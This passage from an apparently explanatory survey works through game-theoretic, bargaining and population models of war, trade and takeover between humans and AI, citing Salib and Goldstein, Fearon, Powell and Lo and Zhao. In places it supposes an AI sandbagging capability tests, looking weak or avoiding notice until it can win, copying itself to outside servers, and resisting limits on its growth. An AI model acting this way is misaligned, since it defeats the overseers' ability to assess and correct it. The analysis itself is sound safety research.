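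The arrangement also depends on the exact payoffs. The right changes the original game by transferring 1500 from humans to the AI when only humans act aggressively. The AI will fight unless the transfer leaves it with more than 1000, and humans will have no reason to exploit the AI unless they keep more than 3000. With 5000 units to divide, any transfer between 1000 and 2000 works. If a one-sided attack were worth 3999 instead of 5000, no transfer could meet both conditions, although the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma.

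Humans would also find it hard to convince the AI that they would respect the right. Every protection requires humans to give something up, so the AI would expect them to withdraw it once they had to give up too much. Salib and Goldstein, like Mohseni, add that a side losing its lead has a reason to strike early. They call this a Thucydides trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the growth of Athenian power.

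A contract in which each side promised not to attack would fail because nobody could enforce it after an attack. If the AI broke it and destroyed or disempowered humanity, there would be no court and perhaps nobody left to sue, and if humans broke it, they would have destroyed the only party with a claim.

### How trade changes the game

However, courts can enforce small bargains. Suppose an AI agrees to design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Honest exchange is worth 3 to each side, and no exchange is worth 1. Without enforceable contracts, a party that cheats by taking the other's contribution and giving nothing gets 5 and leaves the other with 0, so both would cheat and no exchange would take place. If the victim can sue, cheating brings only 2, so honest exchange becomes the best choice.

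This is why Salib and Goldstein want AIs to have contract rights. AIs would also need property rights, since otherwise anyone could confiscate their earnings. They would need the right to sue over deliberate damage too, or humans could dictate terms by threatening to destroy them.

A bargain is worth only 3 and an attack is worth 5,000, but an attack ends the game, while trade can continue. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001. If both expect to trade at least that often, they face the following choice.

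| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0, 5000 | more than 5000 each |

Peace is now an equilibrium even though the AI's goals have not changed, because a side that attacks a willing trading partner ends up with less than it would by trading.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and note only that it would increase the number of exchanges needed. With a discount factor γ, an endless series of exchanges worth 3 each has a present value of 3/(1−γ). This equals 5000 when γ is 0.9994, so peace becomes preferable when γ is above that value.

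| γ per exchange | Value of trading forever | Value of attacking now | Better choice if humans will trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 300 | 5000 | Attack |
| 0.999 | 3000 | 5000 | Attack |
| 0.9994 | 5000 | 5000 | Equal |
| 0.9999 | 30,000 | 5000 | Trade |

The more often the two sides trade, the less patient the AI has to be for peace to last. If they trade once a year, the AI has to value next year's reward at 99.94% of the same reward today, but if they trade every day, 80% is enough. A law that made trade quick and frequent could therefore maintain peace with a much less patient AI.

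This threshold may be too strict, because it is based only on the gains from trade. In the original game, each side gets 3000 by pursuing its own projects in peace. If trading partners also keep this 3000, trade has to make up only the remaining 2000, and the threshold falls to γ = 0.9985. With daily trade, the AI would have to value a reward a year away at least 58% as much as the same reward today.

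But any risk that trade will end makes peace less attractive. Suppose there is a probability p after each exchange that humans cancel the AI's rights and switch it off. The value of trading becomes 3/(1 − γ(1−p)). Under the stricter threshold, an AI with γ = 0.9999 stays peaceful only if p is below about 1 in 2,000, which with daily trade is a risk of about 17% a year.

The 1,667 exchanges also have to lie in the future, because what the AI has already earned gives it no reason to keep the peace if it can attack without losing those earnings. Salib and Goldstein's formal proof assumes that an attacker does lose them. In their three-round example, honest exchange brings each side 4 per round, and a successful attack leaves the attacker with 10 in total, whatever it earned earlier. After two rounds of trade each side has 8, so another exchange would bring it to 12 and an attack would bring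 it to 10. If the attacker kept its 8, it would end up with 18 by attacking, and peace would break down in the last round. Both sides would foresee this and attack in the round before, and by the same reasoning they would attack in the first round. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge in a footnote that peace requires a game without a predetermined last round.

### Trust, and evidence from human trade

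Trade turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, so mutual attack remains an equilibrium. Let V be the value of lasting trade and x the probability that humans will trade rather than attack. The AI does better by trading if

x > 1000 / (V − 4000)

If V is 5100, the AI has to be 91% sure that humans won't attack before it will ignore them. If V is 6000, it has to be 50% sure, and if V is 30,000, about 4% is enough. Trade worth barely more than an attack would therefore keep the peace only if the two sides already trusted each other.

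Salib and Goldstein argue for granting the rights before any AI is dangerous. Because humans would be giving up profits they could have taken by force, the grant would be a believable sign that they meant to trade.

They also cite evidence that trade has reduced conflict between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Among studies of trade and war between countries, about twice as many link trade with peace as find the opposite. These findings support the general idea, but in none of these cases could one side expect to replace the other's workers with copies of itself.

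Trade would do less to restrain a spiteful AI. If both sides gain V from trade, peace is worth (1 + w)V to the AI, while a successful attack is still worth 5000 because it leaves humans with nothing. At w = −0.5, trade makes peace the better choice for the AI only if it is worth more than 10,000 to each side, and at w = −1, as in the earlier example, no amount of trade is enough.

### Would humans have anything to sell?

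Peace through trade fails if humans have nothing that the AI wants. At first, humans could sell it resources, such as computers, but only until it had bought the ones it valued most. After that, they would have to sell their labour. Salib and Goldstein expect people to remain better than AIs at some tasks for a while, perhaps delicate manual work, but eventually to lose this advantage.

They argue that people could still find work because of comparative advantage, which means being able to do a task at a lower opportunity cost than someone else. In their example, Alice is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Betty takes an hour and charges $300. Alice hires Betty because preparing it herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. The economist Noah Smith has argued for similar reasons that human labour could keep its value alongside superhuman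 AIs.

Suppose an AI's only goal is to discover prime numbers. It could repair its own servers better than any human, but controlling the repair robots would tie up computer chips it could use to search for primes. Humans don't need those chips to live. The AI might therefore hire people to do the repairs and pay them with something that takes little computing to produce, such as a vaccine formula.

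The outcome changes if the AI is short of energy instead of chips. Humans need energy too, and the AI could use it more efficiently, so it would do better to seize the power supply and let people starve. The argument from comparative advantage works only if human workers use little of the AI's scarcest resource, and if the AI always has something valuable to do with more of it.

Salib and Goldstein suggest that greater power could make such conflicts less likely, for instance if the AI helped build fusion reactors and no longer lacked energy. But a powerful AI might also end its shortage of chips, which would remove the reason to hire people.

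Comparative advantage also shows only that both sides can gain from trade, but peace requires the gain to be large enough. If human labour became so marginal that each exchange gave the AI 0.3 instead of 3, the minimum discount factor at which it preferred peace would rise from 0.9994 to 0.99994. Salib and Goldstein reply that a more capable AI has more valuable uses for its chips, so it gains more by leaving lesser tasks to humans. This could keep the gains large, but a more capable AI would also lose less in a war. They accept that trade would no longer protect humans from an AI that faced almost no risk in a war, or from one with no constraints on its own work.

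### Would rights help AIs gain power?

An AI that can earn money can also buy weapons, computers and political influence. Salib and Goldstein answer this worry by considering how strong the AI is when it receives rights. Humans could still control a weak AI after granting it rights, and an overwhelmingly strong one could defeat humans with or without them. Rights matter for an AI of moderate power, which would attack at once without them. At worst, they argue, rights delay a war that would have happened anyway.

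A delay could still make the war more destructive, because the AI might use the time to become too strong to resist. Suppose humans have a 50% chance of losing a war today. If war is certain without AI rights, granting them reduces the risk of defeat as long as there is less than a 50% chance that the AI will use them to become unbeatable and then attack. If the chance of war without rights is only 20%, the risk of defeat is 10%, and rights help only if the chance of the AI becoming unbeatable and attacking is below 10%. The argument for rights therefore depends heavily on the claim that war is the default outcome.

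Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. An AI might have to disclose how it uses its computing power, and the law might forbid it to improve its own abilities without human oversight or to invest in weapons. Fines would depend on how much a violation helped the AI gain uncontrollable power, even if no one had yet been harmed. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs any general right to privacy, to copy themselves or to improve themselves.

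Humans could also make war more damaging to the AI. Salib and Goldstein propose an imperfect off-switch, or a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI tried to take over. Losing those chips would hurt the AI far more than it would people.

### More players, more moves and changing power

Treating each side as a single player leaves out differences within it. Salib and Goldstein justify modeling a single AI partly by arguing that the first AGI might discourage investment in others. They justify modeling humans as a single player by arguing that the law coordinates millions of people who would otherwise act separately.

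Humans would have to coordinate very well. Suppose that any one of several companies or governments could start a war, and that the AI gives each one an independent 95% chance of not attacking. With ten of them, the chance that none will attack is about 60%. With fourteen, it falls below 50%, which is too low for peace if lasting trade is worth 6000.

A second AI could make an attack less tempting. If the first AI would have to face this rival after defeating humans, and would then lose everything with probability s, attacking is worth 5000(1 − s) to it. That is less than the 3000 it gets from peace when s is above 40%. But two AIs with compatible goals might join forces instead, so adding more AIs would not necessarily make humans safer.

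The payoffs also change if the human player is the company that runs the AI. A young AI might depend on the company's engineers and computers, so suppose it would get only 2000 by attacking, and the company only 2500 by destroying its best product. Both now prefer peace, which gives each of them 3000, although each would still fight if it expected an attack. As the AI learns to manage without the company, its payoff from attacking rises. Once that payoff passes 3000, attack is again the AI's dominant strategy. The company would still prefer peace, but it can predict what the AI will do, so it has to attack as well.

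Limiting each side to two moves is another simplification. An AI could copy itself to outside servers and then leave people alone, or make itself too useful to remove, as Clark suggested. Neither fits well as "attack" or "ignore". Salib and Goldstein add obedience and trade in their later games, but neither side in the basic game can threaten, retreat or offer a compromise. Goldstein considers such bargaining in a separate paper on war.

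Perhaps the most serious limitation is that the game is static. An attack is worth 5000 in every round, no matter how much the AI has learned or earned in earlier rounds. Suppose instead that both sides know the AI will be strong enough in round 1,000 to prefer war. In round 999, humans can trade once more for 3 and then fight for 1000, or attack at once for 5000. They attack, and because the AI can predict this, peace breaks down in earlier rounds too, just as it does when both sides know which round is the last.

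Salib and Goldstein believe that trade avoids the Thucydides trap because it makes both sides richer. This works only if the gains from trade keep pace with the growing value of an attack, or if the duties they propose limit the AI's power. Uncertainty about the date would also help, because it would replace a known deadline with a small risk in each round. With daily trade and γ = 0.9999, humans would still prefer peace if they put the chance of a successful surprise attack below about 17% a year.

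## Bargaining between humans and AI breaks down into war

In the attack-or-ignore game, neither side can offer the other a compromise. Real opponents usually can, and most of their disputes end without a war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why some disputes still lead to war. War is costly, so two rational states should prefer to agree beforehand on roughly what each could expect to win by fighting. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, published online in *AI and Society* in July 2025, Goldstein applies Fearon's model to humans and AI and concludes that the usual reasons for peace may fail.

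### Why a deal is better than a war

Suppose humans and an AI are dividing a resource of size 1, such as the world's computing power, and x is the AI's share. Each side wants as much as it can get. If they fight, the winner takes everything, and the AI wins with probability q. Whoever wins, the fighting itself lowers the AI's payoff by c_A and the humans' payoff by c_H. On average, war is then worth q − c_A to the AI and 1 − q − c_H to humans.

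The AI prefers a deal to war if x is greater than q − c_A. Humans prefer it if 1 − x is greater than 1 − q − c_H, which means that x is less than q + c_H. Both sides therefore prefer peace for any share in the range

q − c_A < x < q + c_H

This bargaining range is c_A + c_H wide, so some deal is better for both sides as long as war costs them anything. In Fearon's example, two people can split $100 by agreement, or pay $20 each to fight for all of it with even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

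Suppose that the AI has an even chance of winning, that c_A = 0.1 and that c_H = 0.3. Both sides then do better than war with any deal that gives the AI a share between 0.4 and 0.8. If the AI currently has a share of only 0.05, it would rather fight than accept that. But humans would rather give it slightly more than 0.4, and keep almost 0.6, than fight a war worth 0.2 to them. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that a side that knows what its opponent would settle for always does better to concede that much than to fight, however large the concession.

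Goldstein measures the cost of war as the fraction d of the resource that it destroys. With even odds and d = 0.2, war is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each side, so the AI's share can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. (His preprint gives the top of the range as what war is worth to humans, when it should be 1 minus that amount.)

Conflicting goals therefore do not produce war by themselves. The AI in this model wants everything and gives human welfare no weight (w = 0), yet it prefers a deal to war. Fearon notes one exception, a side that enjoys fighting for its own sake.

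Spite alone does not remove the bargaining range, because a spiteful AI can also hurt humans by demanding a larger share. If the AI gives weight w to what humans end up with, the width of the range becomes (c_A + c_H)/(1 − w). At w = −1, the range is half as wide as at w = 0. With the costs above, the AI now insists on at least q + 0.1 instead of q − 0.1, while humans will still concede up to q + 0.3. A deal is impossible only when q is above 0.9, because the AI then prefers a war that also harms humans to receiving the whole resource.

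The model also assumes that neither side likes to gamble and that the resource can be divided. Some disputes, such as whether an off-switch exists, seem impossible to divide. Powell replies that the two sides could still draw lots, with the same odds of winning as in a war but none of the damage. But the loser might refuse to accept the result. If rational opponents go to war, then, it is either because they don't know enough about each other or because they cannot trust each other to keep a deal.

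### Disagreement about who would win

Suppose the AI puts its chance of winning at q_A and humans put it at q_H. The AI insists on at least q_A − c_A, and humans offer at most q_H + c_H. No deal satisfies both if

q_A − q_H > c_A + c_H

With costs of 0.1 and 0.3, the estimates have to differ by more than 0.4. The table shows three cases.

| AI's estimate of q | Humans' estimate of q | Least the AI accepts | Most humans offer | Outcome |
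|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | Deal possible |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | War |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.0 | Deal possible |

In the last two rows, the two sides' estimates differ by the same amount, but war follows only when both are optimistic. If each side expects to lose, a deal is easier to find than if they agreed on the odds.

Goldstein gives many reasons why an AI's strength would be hard to judge. Nobody knows how to convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of military victory. There has never been a war between humans and AI, and one might be fought over data and networks instead of land. Biological weapons might not affect an AI. Developers understand little of how their systems reach decisions, and the systems can behave differently outside their training conditions.

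Goldstein thinks the two sides would disagree, though he recognises that a hard question could instead leave them equally unsure. An AI may analyse evidence differently from people, and many people may assume an AI could never be more than a docile tool. If humans are certain of victory, they offer at most 0.3 in the example above, and an AI that puts its chances above 40% will fight.

By Fearon's strict standard, however, neither of these is a disagreement between rational opponents. Two fully rational sides with the same evidence would reach the same estimate, so their estimates can differ only if one side has information the other lacks. Both would gain by sharing it. Fearon argues that they don't because each also wants a better deal, and can get one by appearing stronger than it is.

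War can result even when neither side makes a mistake. Suppose an AI knows its own strength, and humans know only that its chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.7. The weak AI would settle for a 0.1 share and the strong one for 0.6. If humans offer 0.6, they avoid war and keep 0.4. If they offer 0.1, they keep 0.9 when the AI is weak and get a war worth nothing to them when it is strong. That averages 0.45, so they do better by making the low offer and accepting a 50% risk of war. The AI cannot remove the risk by announcing that it is strong, because a weak AI would make the same announcement.

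A side may be unable to prove its strength without giving up some of its advantage. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even. Japan had better intelligence and a good plan of attack, but revealing the plan would have helped Russia defend against the attack. Similarly, an AI that demonstrated how it could disable a power grid would show engineers what to repair.

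*Causes of War*, a survey by Baliga and Sjöström (2024), explains that the prospects for peace depend on what each side keeps secret. If the two sides know each other's strength but not how much each would suffer in a war, a mediator can propose shares in proportion to their strength, and both will accept. If strength is secret, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, even when treaties are enforceable. The difficulties Goldstein describes are mostly about strength.

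*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. A model based on these conditions may identify a dangerous situation without predicting whether war will break out.

### An opponent that is growing stronger

War can also break out when both sides have full information. Goldstein expects AIs to become more powerful as developers use more data and computing power and as AIs increasingly help to improve AI, with some abilities appearing suddenly. Humans would then have to hold a stronger AI to today's terms, which is the problem Mohseni described.

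The condition for war follows from three assumptions:

- A war settles the division for good, so the winner receives the whole resource at every later step.
- The costs of war, c_A and c_H, recur at every step, as they would if the fighting did permanent damage.
- The AI's chance of winning rises from q1 now to q2 at the next step and then stays there. Once stronger, the AI makes the offers, and humans can only accept or fight.

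If humans attack now, they can expect 1 − q1 − c_H at every step. With a discount factor of γ, this is worth

(1 − q1 − c_H) / (1 − γ)

If they wait, the best they can hope for in the first step is the entire resource. From the next step on, the AI offers them just enough to keep them from fighting, which is 1 − q2 − c_H. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + γ(1 − q2 − c_H) / (1 − γ)

Humans do better to attack if the first amount is larger. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and cancelling gives

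γq2 − q1 > (1 − γ)c_H

Fearon, who counts the cost of war only once, has (1 − γ)² in place of (1 − γ).

When γ = 0.9, q1 = 0.2, q2 = 0.7 and c_H = 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.63 − 0.20 = 0.43 and the right-hand side is 0.03, so humans attack. War is worth 0.5/0.1 = 5 to them, while peace is worth at most 1 because the stronger AI would leave them 1 − 0.7 − 0.3 = 0 at every later step.

The AI in this example hasn't attacked, broken a promise or asked for a larger share, and humans know exactly what it wants. With c_A = 0.1, war is worth only (0.2 − 0.1)/0.1 = 1 to it. A permanent division that gave the AI 0.3 would be worth 3 to the AI and 7 to humans, so both would prefer it to war. But the AI would have every reason to demand more at the next step, and humans know this. Humans therefore start the war, and neither side needs to bear the other ill will for this to happen. Fearon stresses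 that the declining side can attack because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear a later attack.

War is more likely if the AI makes all the later offers, but the result in this example holds without that assumption. If humans made those offers, the AI would still insist on q2 − c_A = 0.6, leaving humans with 0.4 at each step. Waiting would then be worth 1 + 9 × 0.4 = 4.6 to humans, still less than 5. In Powell's more general version, a peaceful deal is impossible whenever the shift in power from one step to the next exceeds what the two sides save by not fighting.

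Whether war breaks out therefore depends heavily on how fast the AI's chance of winning rises. Suppose it rises from 0.2 to 0.7 in ten steps of 0.05. At the first step, γq2 − q1 is 0.225 − 0.2 = 0.025, just below 0.03, and it is lower at every later step. The AI can now keep the peace throughout by taking little at first and more as its power grows. By the end it receives the whole resource and humans receive nothing, which a model of war counts as a success because no war occurs.

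This is why Goldstein worries most about sudden jumps. His historical examples include Russia's completion of the Trans-Siberian railway in 1904 and the Iraqi nuclear reactor that Israel bombed in 1981. In 1914, German leaders feared that Russia's growing army would soon let it dominate the Balkans, although Fearon doubts that this alone would have caused the war.

A deal can itself shift power. In Goldstein's examples, the AI becomes weaker in every later negotiation if it accepts an off-switch, and humans become weaker if they allow the AI to improve itself. Baliga and Sjöström call the danger of strengthening an opponent by paying it "Ethelred's trap", after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave, only for them to return.

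Goldstein is too pessimistic in seeing no obvious compromise over self-improvement on the grounds that even a limited right would bring a limited shift in power. Powell reports a later result of Fearon's that two sides can avoid war through a series of small concessions if each one changes their chances of victory only slightly. Powell finds that if war destroys a fraction d of the resource, fighting is certain only if a single concession shifts those chances by at least d/(1 − d), which is 25 percentage points when d = 0.2. Small, monitored improvements might stay below that limit, but an off-switch that either works or doesn't is harder to concede gradually.

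An advantage to striking first creates a similar problem, because a side that waits may let its opponent strike first. If the AI wins 70% of the time when it attacks first and 20% when humans do, it needs a share of at least 0.6 to stay peaceful, but humans will stay peaceful only if its share is at most 0.5. No division meets both conditions, so none can prevent a pre-emptive war. Fearon doubts that the advantage is often this large between states, which live with the same weapons for years without attacking. More often, it narrows the range of divisions both sides would accept and makes other bargaining problems harder to solve. Humans and AI have no comparable record of living with each other's weapons without attacking.

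Peace may also be expensive to maintain. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. In the model, humans who kept the whole resource but spent 0.6 of it at every step on containing the AI would have 0.4 left per step. With q = 0.2 and c_H = 0.3, war would give them 0.5 per step, so they would rather fight, even if containment worked perfectly.

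### Limits that both sides can recognise

Goldstein's third cause concerns what happens after fighting starts. Each side must choose between a limited war and a total war, in which it tries to disable the other completely. He gives these payoffs, with the AI's listed first.

| | Humans fight a total war | Humans fight a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| **AI fights a total war** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
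| **AI fights a limited war** | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

This is an assurance game, in which each side will hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that opponents solve such problems with focal points, which are options that stand out to everyone. If people have to choose the same number without talking, most of them choose 1. In war, a coastline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons can serve as a focal point. If an army stops at the coast, its enemy can recognise the limit, and if the army then crosses the water, the enemy can clearly see that the limit no longer holds.

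These limits usually depend on symmetry, because each side spares the other's cities partly to protect its own. An AI may have no cities, and if any copy of it can fight, it has no civilians either. Humans would then have nothing comparable to spare in return for their own civilians' safety. The AI's computers may be in human cities, so humans could hardly attack them without killing people. Nuclear weapons may threaten an AI no more than other weapons do, and biological weapons may not threaten it at all. Even tit for tat, treating others as they have treated you, requires both sides to know what counts as the same treatment.

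Fearon thinks that a few states facing a pure coordination problem could easily solve it by talking. Powell also considers such games a weak explanation of war, because they don't explain why the players would settle on the worse outcome. Goldstein's point about symmetry is a partial answer, since two sides can talk and still have nothing equivalent to exchange. But they could invent an exchange, as Goldstein goes on to propose.

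It is also unclear whether missing focal points, which make a war worse, would make one more likely to begin. If both sides foresee that any war will be total, they expect it to cost more, which widens the bargaining range and can prevent the war. An AI that puts its chances at 0.7 and humans who put them at 0.2 cannot reach a deal when the costs are 0.1 and 0.3. If the cost to each side is 0.3, they can agree on any share for the AI between 0.4 and 0.5. In the example of the growing AI, humans would no longer attack if a war cost them more than 0.7 per step.

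### Goldstein's remedies

Goldstein proposes reducing disagreement about strength through better tests of AI capabilities, research into how AI systems work, war games, and AIs that analyse evidence as people do. In the earlier example of an AI that might be weak or strong, a reliable test would let humans offer each type what it would accept, raising what they expect to keep from 0.45 to 0.65 and removing the risk of war. But the AI may not want an accurate result. Fearon observes that states hide their strength when revealing it would spoil a surprise attack, and an AI could hide its strength by deliberately doing badly on tests.

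To prevent sudden shifts in power, Goldstein would limit how fast AI capabilities grow and stop AIs from improving other AIs. He expects AIs to resist these limits, because greater abilities help with almost any goal. Fearon's model gives some reason for optimism, since a rising power may gain by restraining its own growth. If the AI in the worked example could prove that its chance of winning would stay at 0.2, it could get a permanent share of between 0.1 and 0.5, worth between 1 and 5 in total, instead of a war worth 1. Proving this would be hard, and humans would also have to stop competing companies and governments from breaking the limits.

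Several proposals would create the missing symmetries. Designers could separate civilian AIs from military ones or give AIs bodies. Goldstein borrows an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard and suggests publishing "price lists" that match each human city to a cluster of computers. He also considers giving AIs a territory of their own, perhaps Antarctica, so that any war would be about its borders. But an AI with its own land, energy and computers would be more powerful and harder to defeat, so removing one cause of war could create another.

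Goldstein also suggests building AIs that think in very different ways from one another, so that they would find it difficult to unite against humans. This is hard to reconcile with making them all reason like people. His remaining proposals are trade, as in his work with Salib, and democracy, either by admitting AIs to existing democracies or by founding a democratic AI state. Democracies have rarely fought each other, but the evidence comes entirely from human states. If AI citizens could copy themselves, they would strain an electoral system in a way no democracy has faced.

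Some of the remedies are meant to change people. Goldstein warns that leaders might start a war on AIs to distract voters from unemployment. He also warns that people who see AIs as outsiders might want them to suffer, but he attributes no such spite to AIs.

### Humans and ant-hills

Goldstein's analysis, like the attack-or-ignore game, covers only AIs of moderate power, which he calls "human-level". He writes that strategic models have "no application to humans who step on ant-hills". The stronger side loses less from conflict as the gap in power grows. People have nothing to gain from an agreement with ants, so they don't negotiate with them.

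Near this limit, the model can still be true, but a peace treaty and a conquest leave humans with almost the same share. The most that humans can keep in any deal the AI prefers to war is 1 − q + c_A. That is 0.6 when q = 0.5 and c_A = 0.1, but only 0.002 when q = 0.999 and c_A = 0.001. In the second case, a bargain still exists, but it leaves humans with at most 0.2% of the resource, and an AI that found negotiating more trouble than that share was worth would take what it wanted.

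Some readers replied to Goldstein online that this limit excludes the case that matters most. Goldstein assumes that "human level" is a wide band, but one reader thought it might be a point that AI could pass quickly. Another compared an AI catastrophe to a hurricane or an asteroid, which nobody can negotiate with, and thought that for ants facing people, working out how to bargain would be a small part of the problem. Goldstein is also not entirely consistent about the limit, because he lists a single superintelligent agent among the possible combatants.

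The objection holds for a war against a superintelligence, but the prospect of a superintelligence can still cause a war earlier. Suppose humans foresee that at the next step the AI will be certain to win and leave them nothing. Waiting is worth at most 1 to them. Attacking now is worth (1 − q1 − c_H)/(1 − γ), which is more than 1 if q1 is below γ − c_H. With γ = 0.9 and c_H = 0.3, humans have a reason to attack as long as the AI's present chance of winning is below 60%. An AI that expected this would have a reason to look weak, or to avoid notice until it had passed that point.

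## Humans and AI as two populations that help or harm each other

Population models track the sizes of two groups over time, where each group's growth depends on the size of the other. Biologists use them for species that share a habitat. Unlike in the models discussed so far, nobody decides whether to fight. The closest thing to an onset of hostility is the point at which AI makes the human population start to fall, and that can happen without any change in how the AIs behave.

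### Competition for the same resources

Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra devised the standard equations for competing species in the 1920s. Let N_H be the number of humans and N_A the number of running AIs, each as a fraction of the number that the available resources could support if the other group did not exist. The equations are

dN_H/dt = r_H N_H (1 − N_H − α_H N_A)

dN_A/dt = r_A N_A (1 − N_A − α_A N_H)

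Here r_H and r_A are the growth rates when resources are plentiful. The coefficient α_H measures how much of what humans need the AIs use. At α_H = 0.5, a full-sized AI population uses half of it. The coefficient α_A measures the effect of humans on AIs in the same way. The outcome depends on whether each coefficient is above or below 1.

| α_H | α_A | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Both survive, each at 67% of its maximum |
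| 0.8 | 0.5 | Humans survive at 33%, AIs at 83% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | Humans die out |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | AIs die out |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | One side dies out, depending on the starting numbers and growth rates |

Suppose that α_H is 1.5 and the AIs have reached their maximum. The human growth rate is then (1 − 1.5)r_H = −0.5r_H, even when very few people are left. If r_H is 2% a year, the human population shrinks by 1% a year and halves about every 70 years.

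The AIs in this example affect people only by using energy, land or water, which leaves people with less. If each AI uses almost twice as much, the example moves from the second row of the table to the third. The equations contain no utility, so the weight on human welfare, w, does not appear in them.

### Adding deliberate attacks

Affili, Dipierro and colleagues (2020), in *Civil Wars*, added a term for strategic aggression. Their subject is war between two human populations that share a territory, not AI, although they also apply the model to a company that spreads a computer virus to ruin a competitor. (In reviewing the older equations, they write that one population also dies out when both coefficients are below 1. In fact both survive, as in the first two rows of the table.)

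In their model, each member of the aggressive population attacks a member of the other with some probability in each period. A fight can kill either person or both, and war also lowers the birth rate on each side. If u is the size of the aggressive population and v the size of the other, then after rescaling

du/dt = u(1 − u − v) − acu

dv/dt = ρv(1 − u − v) − au

Here, a is the level of aggression, c is the loss the attackers suffer for each loss they inflict, and ρ is the growth rate of the attacked population divided by that of the attackers.

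In the Lotka–Volterra equations, the harm that one group does to the other is proportional to the product of their numbers, so it shrinks as the victims become rare. The harm term au instead depends only on the number of attackers, because the attackers seek out their victims. The attacked population can therefore reach zero in a finite time rather than only approaching it.

For example, suppose that ρ = 1, u = 0.4 and v = 0.6. If a = 0, the two populations together use exactly the available resources, and neither ever changes. Any other mix that adds up to 1 would last just as long. Once a is positive, almost every starting point leads to the end of one side. The equations give

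d(v/u)/dt = a(c × v/u − 1)

so the attackers win if v/u is below 1/c. In the example v/u is 1.5. If c = 0.5, the limit is 2 and the attackers win. If c = 1, the limit is 1 and the attackers' own losses destroy them.

The size of a affects only how long this takes. With c = 0.5, the attacked population lasts about 28 units of time at a = 0.1 and about 277 at a = 0.01. (One unit is the time in which the attackers would multiply by 2.7 if resources were unlimited.) Affili and colleagues prove that when ρ = 1, no choice of strategy changes who wins. When the two sides grow at different rates, the level of aggression can also affect who wins, and attackers can win some wars only by changing it partway through.

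Even a positive a does not imply a wish to do harm. In the example with c = 0.5, the winners eventually grow from 0.4 to 1 because they no longer have to share, so a population that cared only about its own numbers would have reason enough to attack.

### Why AIs might evolve to help people

In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines would depend on humans and so would treat them kindly. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) tests this idea with a model of natural selection.

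The AI population consists of instances, each a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a reference model. Instances that inherit the same policy, such as those of one model family, form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes three months to a year. The money and attention that an instance brings in lead to more instances in the next generation.

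An instance can behave in two ways. An aligned instance spends a fraction c of its resources on a service to people, such as public health. A self-directed instance spends everything on replication. The aligned share, f_A, is the proportion of a lineage's instances that are aligned. (This c is a different quantity from the one in the war model.)

Helping people slows a lineage's growth somewhat. It may also make humans richer and better able to pay for computers, but lineages that do nothing for people benefit from that just as much. Butler's argument fails as it stands because, although lineages depend on humans, none gains an advantage over the others by helping them.

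Lo and Zhao find a possible advantage in shared failures. Instances of a lineage share the same weights and infrastructure, so a single fault, power shortage or coordinated shutdown can stop them all at once. Such a shock occurs with probability p in each generation. Humans then restore each aligned instance with probability s, called the targeting accuracy, and each self-directed one with probability 1 − s. The targeting accuracy is 1 if humans restore only aligned instances and 1/2 if they ignore conduct. The table gives the average number of offspring per instance.

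| | After a shock | In a normal generation |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned** | s·h_H + h_A | m(1 − c) |
| **Self-directed** | (1 − s)·h_H + h_A | m |

Here h_H is humans' capacity to restore instances, h_A is the lineage's capacity to restore itself, and m is the normal number of offspring.

Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so one disastrous generation can cancel many good ones. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run is therefore the one with the highest average logarithm of growth:

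I_A = p log[h_A + (1 − s)h_H + f_A(2s − 1)h_H] + (1 − p) log[m(1 − c·f_A)]

If s is above 1/2, the aligned share that maximises this is

f_A* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

A negative result means no alignment, and a result above 1 means full alignment. The term p/c is the value of alignment as insurance against shocks. The next term subtracts the help that self-directed instances receive by mistake, and the last term subtracts what the lineage can do for itself.

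If p = 0.02 and c = 0.10, the best aligned share with perfect targeting and no capacity for self-restoration is 0.02/0.10 = 20%. A lineage that never helped anyone would grow about 2% faster in normal generations, but the first shock would wipe it out. If instead s = 0.95 and h_A/h_H = 0.05, the best share falls to 0.20 − 0.054 − 0.054, or about 9%.

In Saklakov's model, a higher risk of shutdown gives the AI more reason to fight. In the population model, raising p from 0.02 to 0.05 increases the aligned share in the last example from 9% to 39%, because people consider an AI's conduct when they decide what to restart.

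Besides offering restoration, humans could reward aligned instances in normal generations with a fraction B of the normal yield. Lo and Zhao prove that full alignment wins if (2s − 1)B is at least c. In the example with s = 0.95, a reward of about 11% is enough.

### Some alignment and enough alignment

Without such rewards, some alignment survives only if humans target their help accurately enough. The threshold is

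s_min = [(1 − p)c(1 + h_A/h_H) + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p]

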